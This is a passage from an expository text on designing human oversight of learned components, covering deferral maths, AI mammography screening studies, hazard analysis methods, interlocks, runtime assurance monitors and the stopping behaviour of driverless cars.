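A component's confidence can also determine whether it decides a case or defers, which means handing the case to a person. The basic rule is to defer when the person's expected loss is lower than the component's. To calculate expected loss, multiply the probability of each possible error by the harm it would do, then add the results. The person's total should also include the cost of their time.

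Suppose a component estimates a 3% chance that a scan shows a tumour, and the hospital assigns a loss of 50 to a missed tumour and 1 to an unnecessary follow-up. Clearing the patient has an expected loss of 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, and ordering a follow-up has an expected loss of 0.97 × 1 = 0.97, so ordering a follow-up is the component's better choice. A radiologist who misses 10% of such tumours and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients has an expected loss of about 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. The component should hand over the scan unless the hospital values the radiologist's time, on the same scale, at more than 0.97 − 0.2 = 0.77.

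If the chance of a tumour is 0.1%, clearing the scan has an expected loss of 0.05. Referring it to the radiologist has an expected loss of about 0.055, mostly from false alarms, so the component should clear the scan even without counting the radiologist's time.

A rule that defers uncertain cases to operators can increase errors if the designer underestimates how often operators get those cases wrong. Cases that confuse the component are often hard for people too, so the designer needs the operators' error rate on the deferred cases. Suppose a component is unsure about 200 of 1,000 cases and would get 20 of them wrong, while it makes 8 errors in the other 800. If operators got 5% of the deferred cases wrong, the same as their average over all cases, deferral would cut the total from 28 errors to 18. If they got 15% wrong, the total would rise to 38.

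Workload can cause a similar mistake, so a designer should compare the total loss at each workload. Suppose operators get 5% of cases wrong when they handle 200 a day but 9% when they handle 400, and the component would get 7% of the extra 200 wrong. A designer who compared only 5% with 7% would give the extra cases to the operators. This would increase daily errors from 24 (10 by the operators and 14 by the component) to 36, because the operators would also do worse on the cases they already had.

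Deferral also cannot catch an error that the component makes with high confidence, because that case never reaches a person.

### The PRAIM study and its safety net

A person usually checks the component, but designers can also have the component check the person. In the joint error formula, *e* is then the person's error rate and *m* is the chance that the component fails to catch the person's error.

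Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied such a system in Germany's breast-screening programme. Their study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, of whom 260,739 had at least one radiologist who used the AI. Two radiologists normally read each set of X-rays independently. The AI worked in two ways:

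- It tagged the examinations it considered clearly unsuspicious as "normal", which was 59% of those in the AI group.
- For the 1.5% it considered highly suspicious, it kept its view hidden at first. If the radiologist judged the images unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and asked them to reconsider.

With the safety net, the radiologist decides first and sees an alert only if the model disagrees. Radiologists received 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls for further tests, which found 204 cancers, or about one for every 11 alerts. The researchers say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have found some of them anyway.

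The other 337 women had further tests and were not diagnosed with cancer. Reading also took longer, with a median of 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for untagged ones. If each alert added 70 seconds, they added about 43 hours in total, or 13 minutes per cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers. The researchers planned to examine this after two to three years of follow-up.

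After adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the control group. The AI group's rate was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no rise in recalls. Much of the increase came from very early cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, some of which might never have harmed the woman.

Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so the study was not randomised. Some used it mainly for examinations tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this.

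The "normal" tags may also have caused some misses. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI considered normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. At that rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group. Radiologists may have searched tagged images less thoroughly, and they read them faster, in a median of 16 seconds. Chance or their choice of which examinations to read with the AI could also explain the difference. Even if the tags caused the entire shortfall of 16 cancers, the safety net helped radiologists find far more than that.

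Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and the reading workload would have fallen by more than half. This would be full deferral, because the component would decide the easy cases alone.

### The MASAI trial and independent readers

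MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, tested a different arrangement. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI's risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and that the AI marked suspicious areas for them. This arrangement reduced the reading work by 44%.

Earlier results had shown that radiologists found more cancers with the AI, but some of the extra cancers might have been harmless. The final results therefore focused on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant,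 since the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the result met the trial's main test by ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, so the share of cancers missed fell from about 26% to 20%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms did not become more common.

MASAI tested the triage and the marks together, so the result does not show how the marks alone affected *m*. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the trial was also limited to one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and one country, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. England launched a trial in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

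A component can also work as an extra reader whose opinion the radiologists do not see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. The AI cannot influence the first readings, but the AI and both radiologists may still miss the same cancer. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, similarly notes that using a further reader to settle disagreements can correct an AI error only if the human readers do not make the same error.

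### Detecting operator errors in nuclear plants

Researchers have also tried to use AI to detect or predict errors by industrial operators. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi et al., 2024) reviews this work for nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Some models look for patterns in past errors, some predict when an error is likely, and others recommend what an operator should do. One nuclear project, HuREX, collects data from simulators and real events and uses statistical models to estimate how likely operators are to make errors.

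To detect that someone has just closed the wrong valve, a system would have to compare the crew's actions and the plant's readings with those expected at that step of the procedure. A prediction that a tired crew is more likely to err could help a supervisor plan a shift, but it would not reveal that a particular error had occurred.

Gursel and colleagues conclude that AI methods can help with human error, but a detector in a control room would need to raise very few false alarms. If operators get one step in 1,000 wrong and the detector wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it will raise about ten false alarms for each real one, even if it catches every error. PRAIM's safety net had a similar ratio, but its radiologists could stop and look again, which a crew dealing with an emergency may not have time to do.

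### Drills with planted failures

Operators seldom see a good component fail, so they get little practice at catching its errors. Drills provide this practice by planting failures. A hospital could, for example, add old scans with known wrong outputs to a radiologist's ordinary work and tell the radiologist afterwards which ones they were. This should lower *m* by making failures less unexpected and by giving operators feedback that they would otherwise get late or never. Airports similarly use software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of bags.

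Drills also give an estimate of *m* during routine work. If a radiologist reads 10,000 scans a year and 1% contain planted errors, the radiologist will see 100 such scans. If the radiologist misses 15, the 95% confidence interval for *m* runs from about 9% to 24%, which is much narrower than a trial with only 20 errors could provide.

Planting failures among real cases adds 1% more reading and requires a reliable way to remove the planted cases before anyone treats a patient because of them. Operators may also become suspicious and overturn more correct outputs. Planted failures may be easier to recognise than real ones, and engineers cannot safely plant them in a car on a public road, so drivers would have to practise in a simulator. There seems to be little direct evidence that such drills help operators catch the real errors of learned components.

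### Patriot and AEGIS crews

Training can also teach operators to rely too much on a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the US Army runs its Patriot air-defence system with how the Navy runs a similar system, AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input. The cases below, from 1988 and 2003, are evidence about crews and procedures, not learned components.

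The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was waiting for human approval, and an operator confirmed the wrong target.

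The Navy gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

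Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can push operators towards accepting wrong information, as the Patriot operators did, or disregarding correct information, as the *Vincennes* crew did. The comparison supports this but cannot show which approach is safer, because the missions differed and such accidents are rare. The manual also dates from three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. A procedure that encourages doubt about a machine can still make a fatal mistake more likely. Under this manual, for example, crews were to assume that an aircraft was hostile if time was short and they could not get the correct identification signal.

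### Usability testing for medical devices

Medical device manufacturers have to look for such problems before they sell a product. Under the international usability standard, IEC 62366-1, they identify situations where a use error could cause harm and test early designs for weaknesses. They then test whether people can use the final design safely. The FDA's 2016 guidance describes a similar final test, in which at least 15 people from each distinct user group carry out the critical tasks under realistic conditions.

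Designers can often learn what to change by seeing why people make errors, even in a small test. But a test with 15 people is too small to measure a low error rate. If one user in 20 makes a certain error, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 will make it.

A test of a learned component should include wrong outputs. Otherwise it may show that doctors can read the screen and press the right buttons, but not whether they notice a false all-clear. If 15 doctors each see one wrong output and all reject it, the 95% upper limit for *m* is still 18%, so a manufacturer who wants to claim a low miss rate needs to test more doctors or show each one more wrong outputs.

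### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

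These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment or the control of critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety laws. Cars and aircraft have their own rules, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

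A common objection to such rules is that they require something people cannot do. People cannot watch an uneventful display attentively for hours, even if a law requires it, and knowing about automation bias does not make them immune to it. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of AI training and still did worse when the advice was wrong. An ineffective overseer can also make an unsafe system look acceptable and be blamed when it fails.

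Article 14 places the main duty on the provider, who must design a system that people can oversee effectively. If operators cannot catch the system's errors under one arrangement, the provider must find another. In PRAIM, for example, radiologists read the images as usual instead of watching the AI, and the software's safety net interrupted them only when its assessment differed strongly from theirs.

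This answer to the objection works better for breast screening than for driving, where a driver may have only seconds to react. It also depends on how regulators judge whether oversight is effective, because the Act sets no maximum miss rate. A provider might try to comply with a stop button and a warning in the manual. Regulators could make that harder by asking providers to measure *m* and *o* in tests with typical operators and realistic component errors.

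## System designs that keep a mistake from causing harm

Even with good interfaces and procedures, operators will sometimes miss a component's error or give the component a wrong answer. A design is error-tolerant if the system catches a single human mistake, corrects it, or makes it harmless. Engineers usually begin by working out which mistakes people could make and when those mistakes would be dangerous.

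### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that can break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, also looks for accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps:

1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as a child's death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
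2. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, showing the commands each one sends and the feedback it receives. A controller can be a person or software.
3. For each command, the analyst looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call these cases "unsafe control actions".
4. The analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen, for example because a controller has a false picture of the situation.

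A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The analyst turns each unsafe action into a constraint, which says what the system must or must not do.

The table applies this method to a remote helper's answer to a driverless car's query about whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus with active signals. In the Austin incident, a helper wrongly answered "No."

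| Unsafe variant | When it is dangerous | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The helper answers "No" while the signals are active | One "No" must not release the car if its own cameras suggest active signals |
| Late answer | The helper's "No" is right for the image, but the signals come on before the car acts | The car must check the scene again before moving and discard old answers |
| Missing answer | No answer comes while the car is blocking an ambulance | The car must wait where others can pass, and the system must send the question to another helper after a set time |
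| Answer about another object | Two buses are in view, and the helper answers about the wrong one | The question must mark the bus in the image, and the car must apply the answer only to that bus |

Leveson and Thomas insist on separating an unsafe action from its causes. "The helper answers 'No' while the signals are active" is an unsafe action, and a blurred image is one possible cause. The constraint against relying on a single "No" helps whether the helper misread the image, pressed the wrong button or was hurrying.

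The fourth step also covers correct answers that end up in the wrong place. For example, if a car sends two queries and the answers arrive in the wrong order, the software might match each answer to the wrong query.

Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, report that in every comparison they know of, it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more. Its results still depend on an analyst thinking of the right circumstances. STPA also considers the worst case and does not estimate probabilities, so analysts cannot use it to tell which constraints are worth adding. Constraints can also conflict. In the table, the constraint against wrong answers makes the car wait more often, but waiting can be dangerous, which is why there is also a constraint against missing answers.

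Researchers have also used STPA in other fields, as in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026). But an analysis can leave out the operator's mistakes even when researchers recognise their importance. A German study of a driverless vehicle, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), identified teleoperation as an important source of unsafe control actions, but it examined only conditions in the vehicle's surroundings and did not analyse human control errors.

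### Foreseeable misuse in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance rather than by a broken part. For example, a working camera system might fail to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". Parasuraman and Riley instead use "misuse" to mean overreliance and "abuse" to mean something designers and managers do. The standard also covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard, so a manufacturer who follows it has to consider a helper's wrong answer, even though that isn't misuse.

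The standard's final draft, which GlobalSpec quotes, distinguishes two kinds of misuse. Direct misuse can itself lead to hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches a system on where it cannot work properly. Indirect misuse prevents the driver from controlling hazardous behaviour that has another cause, as when the car overlooks a stopped vehicle and the driver, who is looking at a phone, cannot correct the error.

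The boundary between misuse and abuse is debatable. Designers can easily foresee that a driver may watch a film, and excluding this behaviour from the analysis will not make it rarer, although a manufacturer could argue that the design need not allow for such a clear violation of the manual.

### Failure-mode analysis for people and machines

In a traditional failure-mode analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail, then the causes, effects and possible controls. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds human and organisational causes, including automation bias, unclear rules about whom to alert and poor control of changes, because these affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure.

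*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) applies the method to each exchange between a person and a machine. It draws the person and the machine each as a loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and marks every point where information passes from one loop to the other. The analyst then asks how each exchange could fail.

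Their example is an imaginary system that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller when an aircraft needs to land unexpectedly. They ask whether the controller might misuse or disuse the recommendation. They also ask how accurate the machine is, how it handles uncertainty, and whether a small change in its input could greatly change its output. The system could fail if its recommendation keeps changing or takes the controller too long to understand.

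The analyst traces each failure backwards to its causes and forwards to its effects. A recommendation that the controller cannot understand, for example, might come from data at the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. If this happens repeatedly, some controllers may start to ignore the system (disuse), while others may accept its recommendations without understanding them (misuse).

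Tracing a failure can also show where to stop it from spreading. Suppose a display turns green when a score is above 50% and red when it is below. A score that moves between 49% and 51% will make the display flicker. If the display turns green only above 55% and red only below 45%, the operator no longer sees a flicker from such small changes. Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method but do not test whether analysts who use it find more hazards than those who don't.

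### Plausibility checks and interlocks

A plausibility check compares an input with other information and flags it if the two do not fit. For example, if a nurse entered a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the entry would be more than double the last recorded weight. A pump with access to that record would detect the mismatch and could prompt the nurse to check the units.

A second source of information does not help if the automatic system never compares it with the first. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes a Boeing 737 that crashed while approaching Amsterdam in 2009. The captain's radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed. The first officer's instruments used a separate altimeter. The crew knew about the failure but did not realise that the autothrottle, which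 controls engine power, was also receiving the wrong readings. The autothrottle provided too little thrust, and the aircraft stalled.

Comparing the two altimeters would have shown that they disagreed, though not which was right. The system could then have disconnected the autothrottle and alerted the crew.

An interlock goes further than a check by blocking an action until a condition holds. For example, an interlock in a car's gearbox stops the driver from shifting into reverse while the car is moving forward. On aircraft, an interlock stops pilots from deploying the thrust reversers in flight. The reversers redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, and using them in the air is dangerous.

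The interlock has to detect that the aircraft has landed, and Leveson and Thomas describe accidents in which it did not. In one, the wheels slid on a very wet runway and did not spin as fast as the software required. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end. In Moscow in 2012, a soft landing in a crosswind failed to trigger the switches that detect weight on the wheels. The pilots increased engine power, expecting the reversers to deploy, but this accelerated the aircraft forwards.

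An interlock lets fewer wrong commands through, but it may also block correct ones, which can raise *o* in the joint error formula. Designers can reduce this risk by using several kinds of evidence or by adding an override that requires a separate, deliberate action. But a pilot who wrongly believes that the aircraft has landed may use the override, so the original mistake can still cause harm.

### Different authority to stop and to release

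When stopping is usually safe, a designer can let one person stop an operation but require more than one to release it. Suppose two people independently watch a machine, and each misses 10% of dangerous situations and wrongly stops 2% of safe operations. If either can stop the machine, they both miss only 1% of dangerous situations, but they wrongly stop about 4% of safe operations. If both have to agree before it stops, they wrongly stop only 0.04% of safe operations but let 19% of dangerous situations continue.

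Letting either person stop the machine is better when a missed danger is much worse than a delay. But Leveson and Thomas warn that shared control can make it unclear who is responsible. If each person expects the other to notice problems, each may miss more than 10% of them, and their misses will no longer be independent.

Under this principle, either the car's cameras or a helper could keep the car waiting for a school bus. The car would pass only if both indicated that the signals were off, or if further evidence resolved a disagreement between them.

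Designers also have to decide in advance which instruction takes priority when two conflict. Feary and Roth describe a 2002 mid-air collision near Lake Constance. An automatic collision-avoidance system gave one crew instructions, and almost immediately afterwards an air traffic controller gave them different ones. The crew followed the controller's instructions, which turned out to be wrong. Written procedures existed, but they were ambiguous.

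### How much a second confirmation helps

The value of a second opinion depends on whether both sources make the same mistakes. Suppose a car's software estimates a 70% chance that a bus's signals are on, and its probabilities are accurate. A helper answers wrongly 5% of the time, whether the signals are on or off.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that the signals are active after a "No". If the car asks this question 100,000 times, the signals are active in 70,000 cases, and helpers wrongly answer "No" in 3,500 of them. They correctly answer "No" in 28,500 of the other 30,000. Of the 32,000 "No" answers, 3,500 are therefore wrong:

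chance of active signals after one "No" = 3,500 / (3,500 + 28,500) = 10.9%

A single "No" is much less reliable than the helper's 95% accuracy might suggest, because the signals were probably active to begin with. A second, independent helper would repeat only 175 (5%) of the 3,500 errors and would confirm 27,075 of the correct answers. After two "No" answers, the chance that the signals are active is about 0.6%.

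But both helpers may see the same poor image, in which sunlight hides the lights or another vehicle covers the stop arms. If so, the second helper is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. The table assumes that each helper is still wrong 5% of the time overall.

| Answers received | Cases with active signals | Cases with inactive signals | Chance that signals are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70,000 | 30,000 | 70% |
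| One "No" | 3,500 | 28,500 | 10.9% |
| Two "No" answers, independent | 175 | 27,075 | 0.6% |
| Two "No" answers, second helper repeats 80% of errors | 2,800 | 28,200 | 9.0% |
| Two "No" answers, second helper repeats all errors | 3,500 | 28,500 | 10.9% |

If the second helper repeats 80% of the first one's errors, adding its answer barely reduces the risk. Swain and Guttmann tried to capture this kind of dependence in their formulas for nuclear plants.

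When the car is uncertain, the helper may also be more likely to be wrong. If whatever confused the software also raises the helper's error rate from 5% to 20%, the chance that the signals are active after one "No" is 37%. The helper's average error rate over all questions would not show this increase.

The system could make the answers more independent by hiding the first helper's answer from the second and showing the second helper images from another camera or a later moment. Asking the same person "Are you sure?" is less effective because, although it can catch a slip such as pressing the wrong button, someone who has misread the image will probably confirm the answer. People may also get used to confirming without looking.

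Extra questions also take up helpers' time. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. In a statement that Smith quotes, the company said the cars sometimes asked helpers for a confirmation check. The sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

A backlog can form quickly. If 70 helpers each take 30 seconds per answer, they can handle 140 requests a minute. If cars send 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, the queue holds 600 requests, and a new one will wait more than four minutes for a helper. A company that requires two answers therefore needs enough staff for its busiest hour, or a rule for handling the most urgent requests first.

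Designers can also make the action reversible, so that a late correction still helps. A car could approach the bus at walking pace and keep checking the signals while it can still stop short of the crossing area. An infusion pump could start an unusual dose slowly to give a nurse time to notice a mistake. These designs reduce the harm that occurs before someone corrects a wrong command, but they do not reduce the number of wrong commands.

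### Runtime assurance

All these measures depend on somebody foreseeing a type of mistake. Runtime assurance places a simple, verified monitor between the main controller and the machine. During operation, the monitor blocks unsafe commands, whatever caused them, and switches to a safe backup.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the main controller can be a person or a neural network, because the monitor does not depend on how the controller works. This is useful when engineers cannot fully verify a learned component, and they do not have to verify the monitor again each time they update that component.

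In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that designers should expect learned models to fail and should judge a system by the protections outside the model that take over when it does.

The monitor cannot simply wait until something dangerous has happened. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It has not hit the wall yet, but no command can save it. A state is safe only if the car can still avoid the wall from there, so the monitor uses this rule:

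*A command passes only if it leads to a state from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe.*

Suppose a car is travelling towards a stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the main controller's command once a second. The distance the car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, which is 400 / 10 = 40 metres.

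With 65 metres left, the monitor compares two possible commands:

- If the car holds its speed for the next second, it travels 20 metres and then needs 40 metres to stop. The total is 60 metres, so the command passes.
- If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 48.4 metres to stop. The total is 69.4 metres, so the monitor blocks the command.

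If the car holds its speed, it has 45 metres left a second later. Holding that speed for another second would again require 60 metres, so the backup takes over and stops the car with 5 metres to spare. The monitor works the same way whether the main controller was a distracted driver or a neural network that missed the vehicle.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor's model of the car is correct. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 80 metres to stop. Braking with 45 metres left, it would still hit the vehicle at about 13 metres per second, or 30 mph. Engineers can set the monitor to use the lower braking rate at all times, but it will then intervene earlier on dry roads, when the driver may still have the situation under control.

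The monitor also has to detect the vehicle. If it relies on the same learned perception as the main controller, one missed detection can make both fail. Ford's emergency braking was separate from the cruise control, but its camera and radar data did not reliably show the stopped car in Philadelphia. A separate distance sensor with a simple rule would make the monitor and controller less likely to fail together, although it may also raise more false alarms.

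A monitor enforces only the rules that its designers have written. A monitor that checks only for collisions with visible objects would not stop a car from passing a stopped school bus on an empty stretch of road. Designers could add a rule that accounts for a child who might step out from behind the bus. If the child might appear 5 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react before braking at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if its speed is no more than 5 metres per second, or about 11 mph. The limit would be lower if the child might appear closer, so it is safer for the car to wait.

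Newer research has started to consider broader rules. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most monitors check whether the next movement is safe, such as whether the car will stay on the road. Its own monitor also checks whether a high-level command would keep the car out of restricted areas and let it finish its route. A similar check could treat the road beside a stopped school bus as a restricted area, but the system would still have to recognise the bus.

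Hobbs and colleagues do not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for a reasonably good main controller. A car whose monitor constantly intervened might avoid collisions, but it would brake too often to be useful and might endanger the traffic behind it.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft shows that runtime assurance can work outside a laboratory. It takes control when the pilot, who is the main controller, is about to fly into the ground. It relies on written rules and a terrain map, not on a learned component.

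In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The aircraft played a recorded altitude warning and then a command to pull up, and an instructor in another aircraft shouted three times over the radio, but the student could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

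A pilot who has blacked out cannot respond to a warning. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that the blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, and that the pilot needs another 15 to recover.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path from its position and compares that path with stored terrain data. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. It intervenes at the last moment, and the pilot can override it.

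The designers' requirements, in order of priority, were "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions" (Shapiro, *Point of Recovery*). Preventing collisions comes last because the system must not put a safe aircraft in danger or interfere with low flying and combat manoeuvres. Pilots would probably stop using a system that often took control without good reason.

Before the Air Force adopted the system, testers made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Shapiro reports that the Air Force had expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life, a forecast that Lockheed Martin's count already exceeds. By 2022, the Air Force credited it with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist.

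These figures are good evidence, but they count successes without comparing accident rates. To count a save, someone has to judge that the pilot would not have recovered in time. That judgment is easy to accept for an unconscious student but may be less certain in other cases. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Comparing the number of such crashes per flight hour with and without the system would test this claim more directly.

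The US Navy is adopting the same approach. Its Super Hornets already have a system that warns pilots about terrain but leaves the recovery to them. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing automatic recovery on Super Hornets and on Growlers, a related aircraft. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that test squadrons have shown a similar system is ready for older Hornets.

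Auto GCAS has an easier task than a similar monitor in a car. The ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance, while a car's monitor has to detect pedestrians and other vehicles as they appear. Pulling up also usually makes an aircraft safer, but hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Auto GCAS's record therefore supports using an independent monitor with a reliable backup, but it does not show that a monitor based on learned perception would work as well.

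### When stopping is not safe

Driverless cars also need a backup for situations they cannot handle. The car then tries to reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by slowing down, pulling over if possible, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. This makes sense if a sensor fails on a quiet road, since a stationary car cannot run into anyone.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out that this approach assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. They collected public reports of stops that caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in travel lanes in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024, several driverless cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather but stopped where they partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp.

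The most serious risk is to people waiting for emergency help. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that the car was sideways across the road after an attempted U-turn. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo and got into the driver's seat after about 30 seconds. The officer then took almost a minute to turn off the automated driving and move the car to a garage.

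Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police say the delay had no serious consequences. But the outcome depended on an officer being available and on another route being open. If the ten cars in North Beach had each taken three minutes to move, one officer would have needed half an hour.

The incidents that Tandon and colleagues list show how stopping can cause harm, but they don't show how often it does, because people are more likely to report a car that blocks an ambulance than one that pulls over without trouble. To tell whether stopping is dangerous on balance, an analyst would need the total number of stops and an estimate of what would have happened if the cars had kept moving.

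Designers can improve where and how cars stop. A car with a failing sensor may be able to drive slowly to a side street or parking area, while one that has lost its brakes has fewer options. Smith has argued that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard, which a car that simply pauses in an active lane would not meet. Smith also notes that robotaxis can block one another, and the company may then have to move them in a particular order.

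Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and other emergency workers. These instructions could clear a road much faster than phoning the company. But understanding them would require another learned component that can make mistakes, and someone could pretend to be a police officer. A designer could limit the damage by letting people at the scene order a car to stop or move aside, but not to ignore its collision checks.

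An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its equivalent of a safe stop is a landing. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that an emergency automatic landing system is now available on more than 15 aircraft models. Its only recorded real-world activation was successful. This shows that the system can work in an emergency, but one success is little evidence of how often it will.

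### Delay weighed against harm

A designer can compare safeguards by scoring the harm from the errors they prevent and the delays they cause. In the school-bus example, suppose an unnecessary one-minute wait scores 1 and passing a bus with active signals scores 100. The table uses the same 100,000 questions and ignores the time helpers take to answer.

| Rule | Cars that pass active signals | Unnecessary waits | Total cost |
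|---|---|---|---|
| Pass after one "No" | 3,500 | 1,500 | 351,500 |
| Pass after two independent "No" answers | 175 | 2,925 | 20,425 |
| Pass after two "No" answers, second helper repeats 80% of errors | 2,800 | 1,800 | 281,800 |
| Always wait for the bus to leave | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Requiring two answers is the cheapest rule if the helpers err independently, in which case the second helper would repeat 5% of the first one's errors. If it repeats about 8% or more, waiting is at least as cheap. With these costs, a company should therefore make its cars wait unless it can show that its helpers are almost independent.

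Waiting is again the better rule if the two answers together take more than about 20 seconds, because the cars then save too little time by passing. Even with independent helpers and instant answers, waiting is better if passing active signals is more than about 155 times as bad as a one-minute delay. Many people would probably choose a much higher figure where children are involved.

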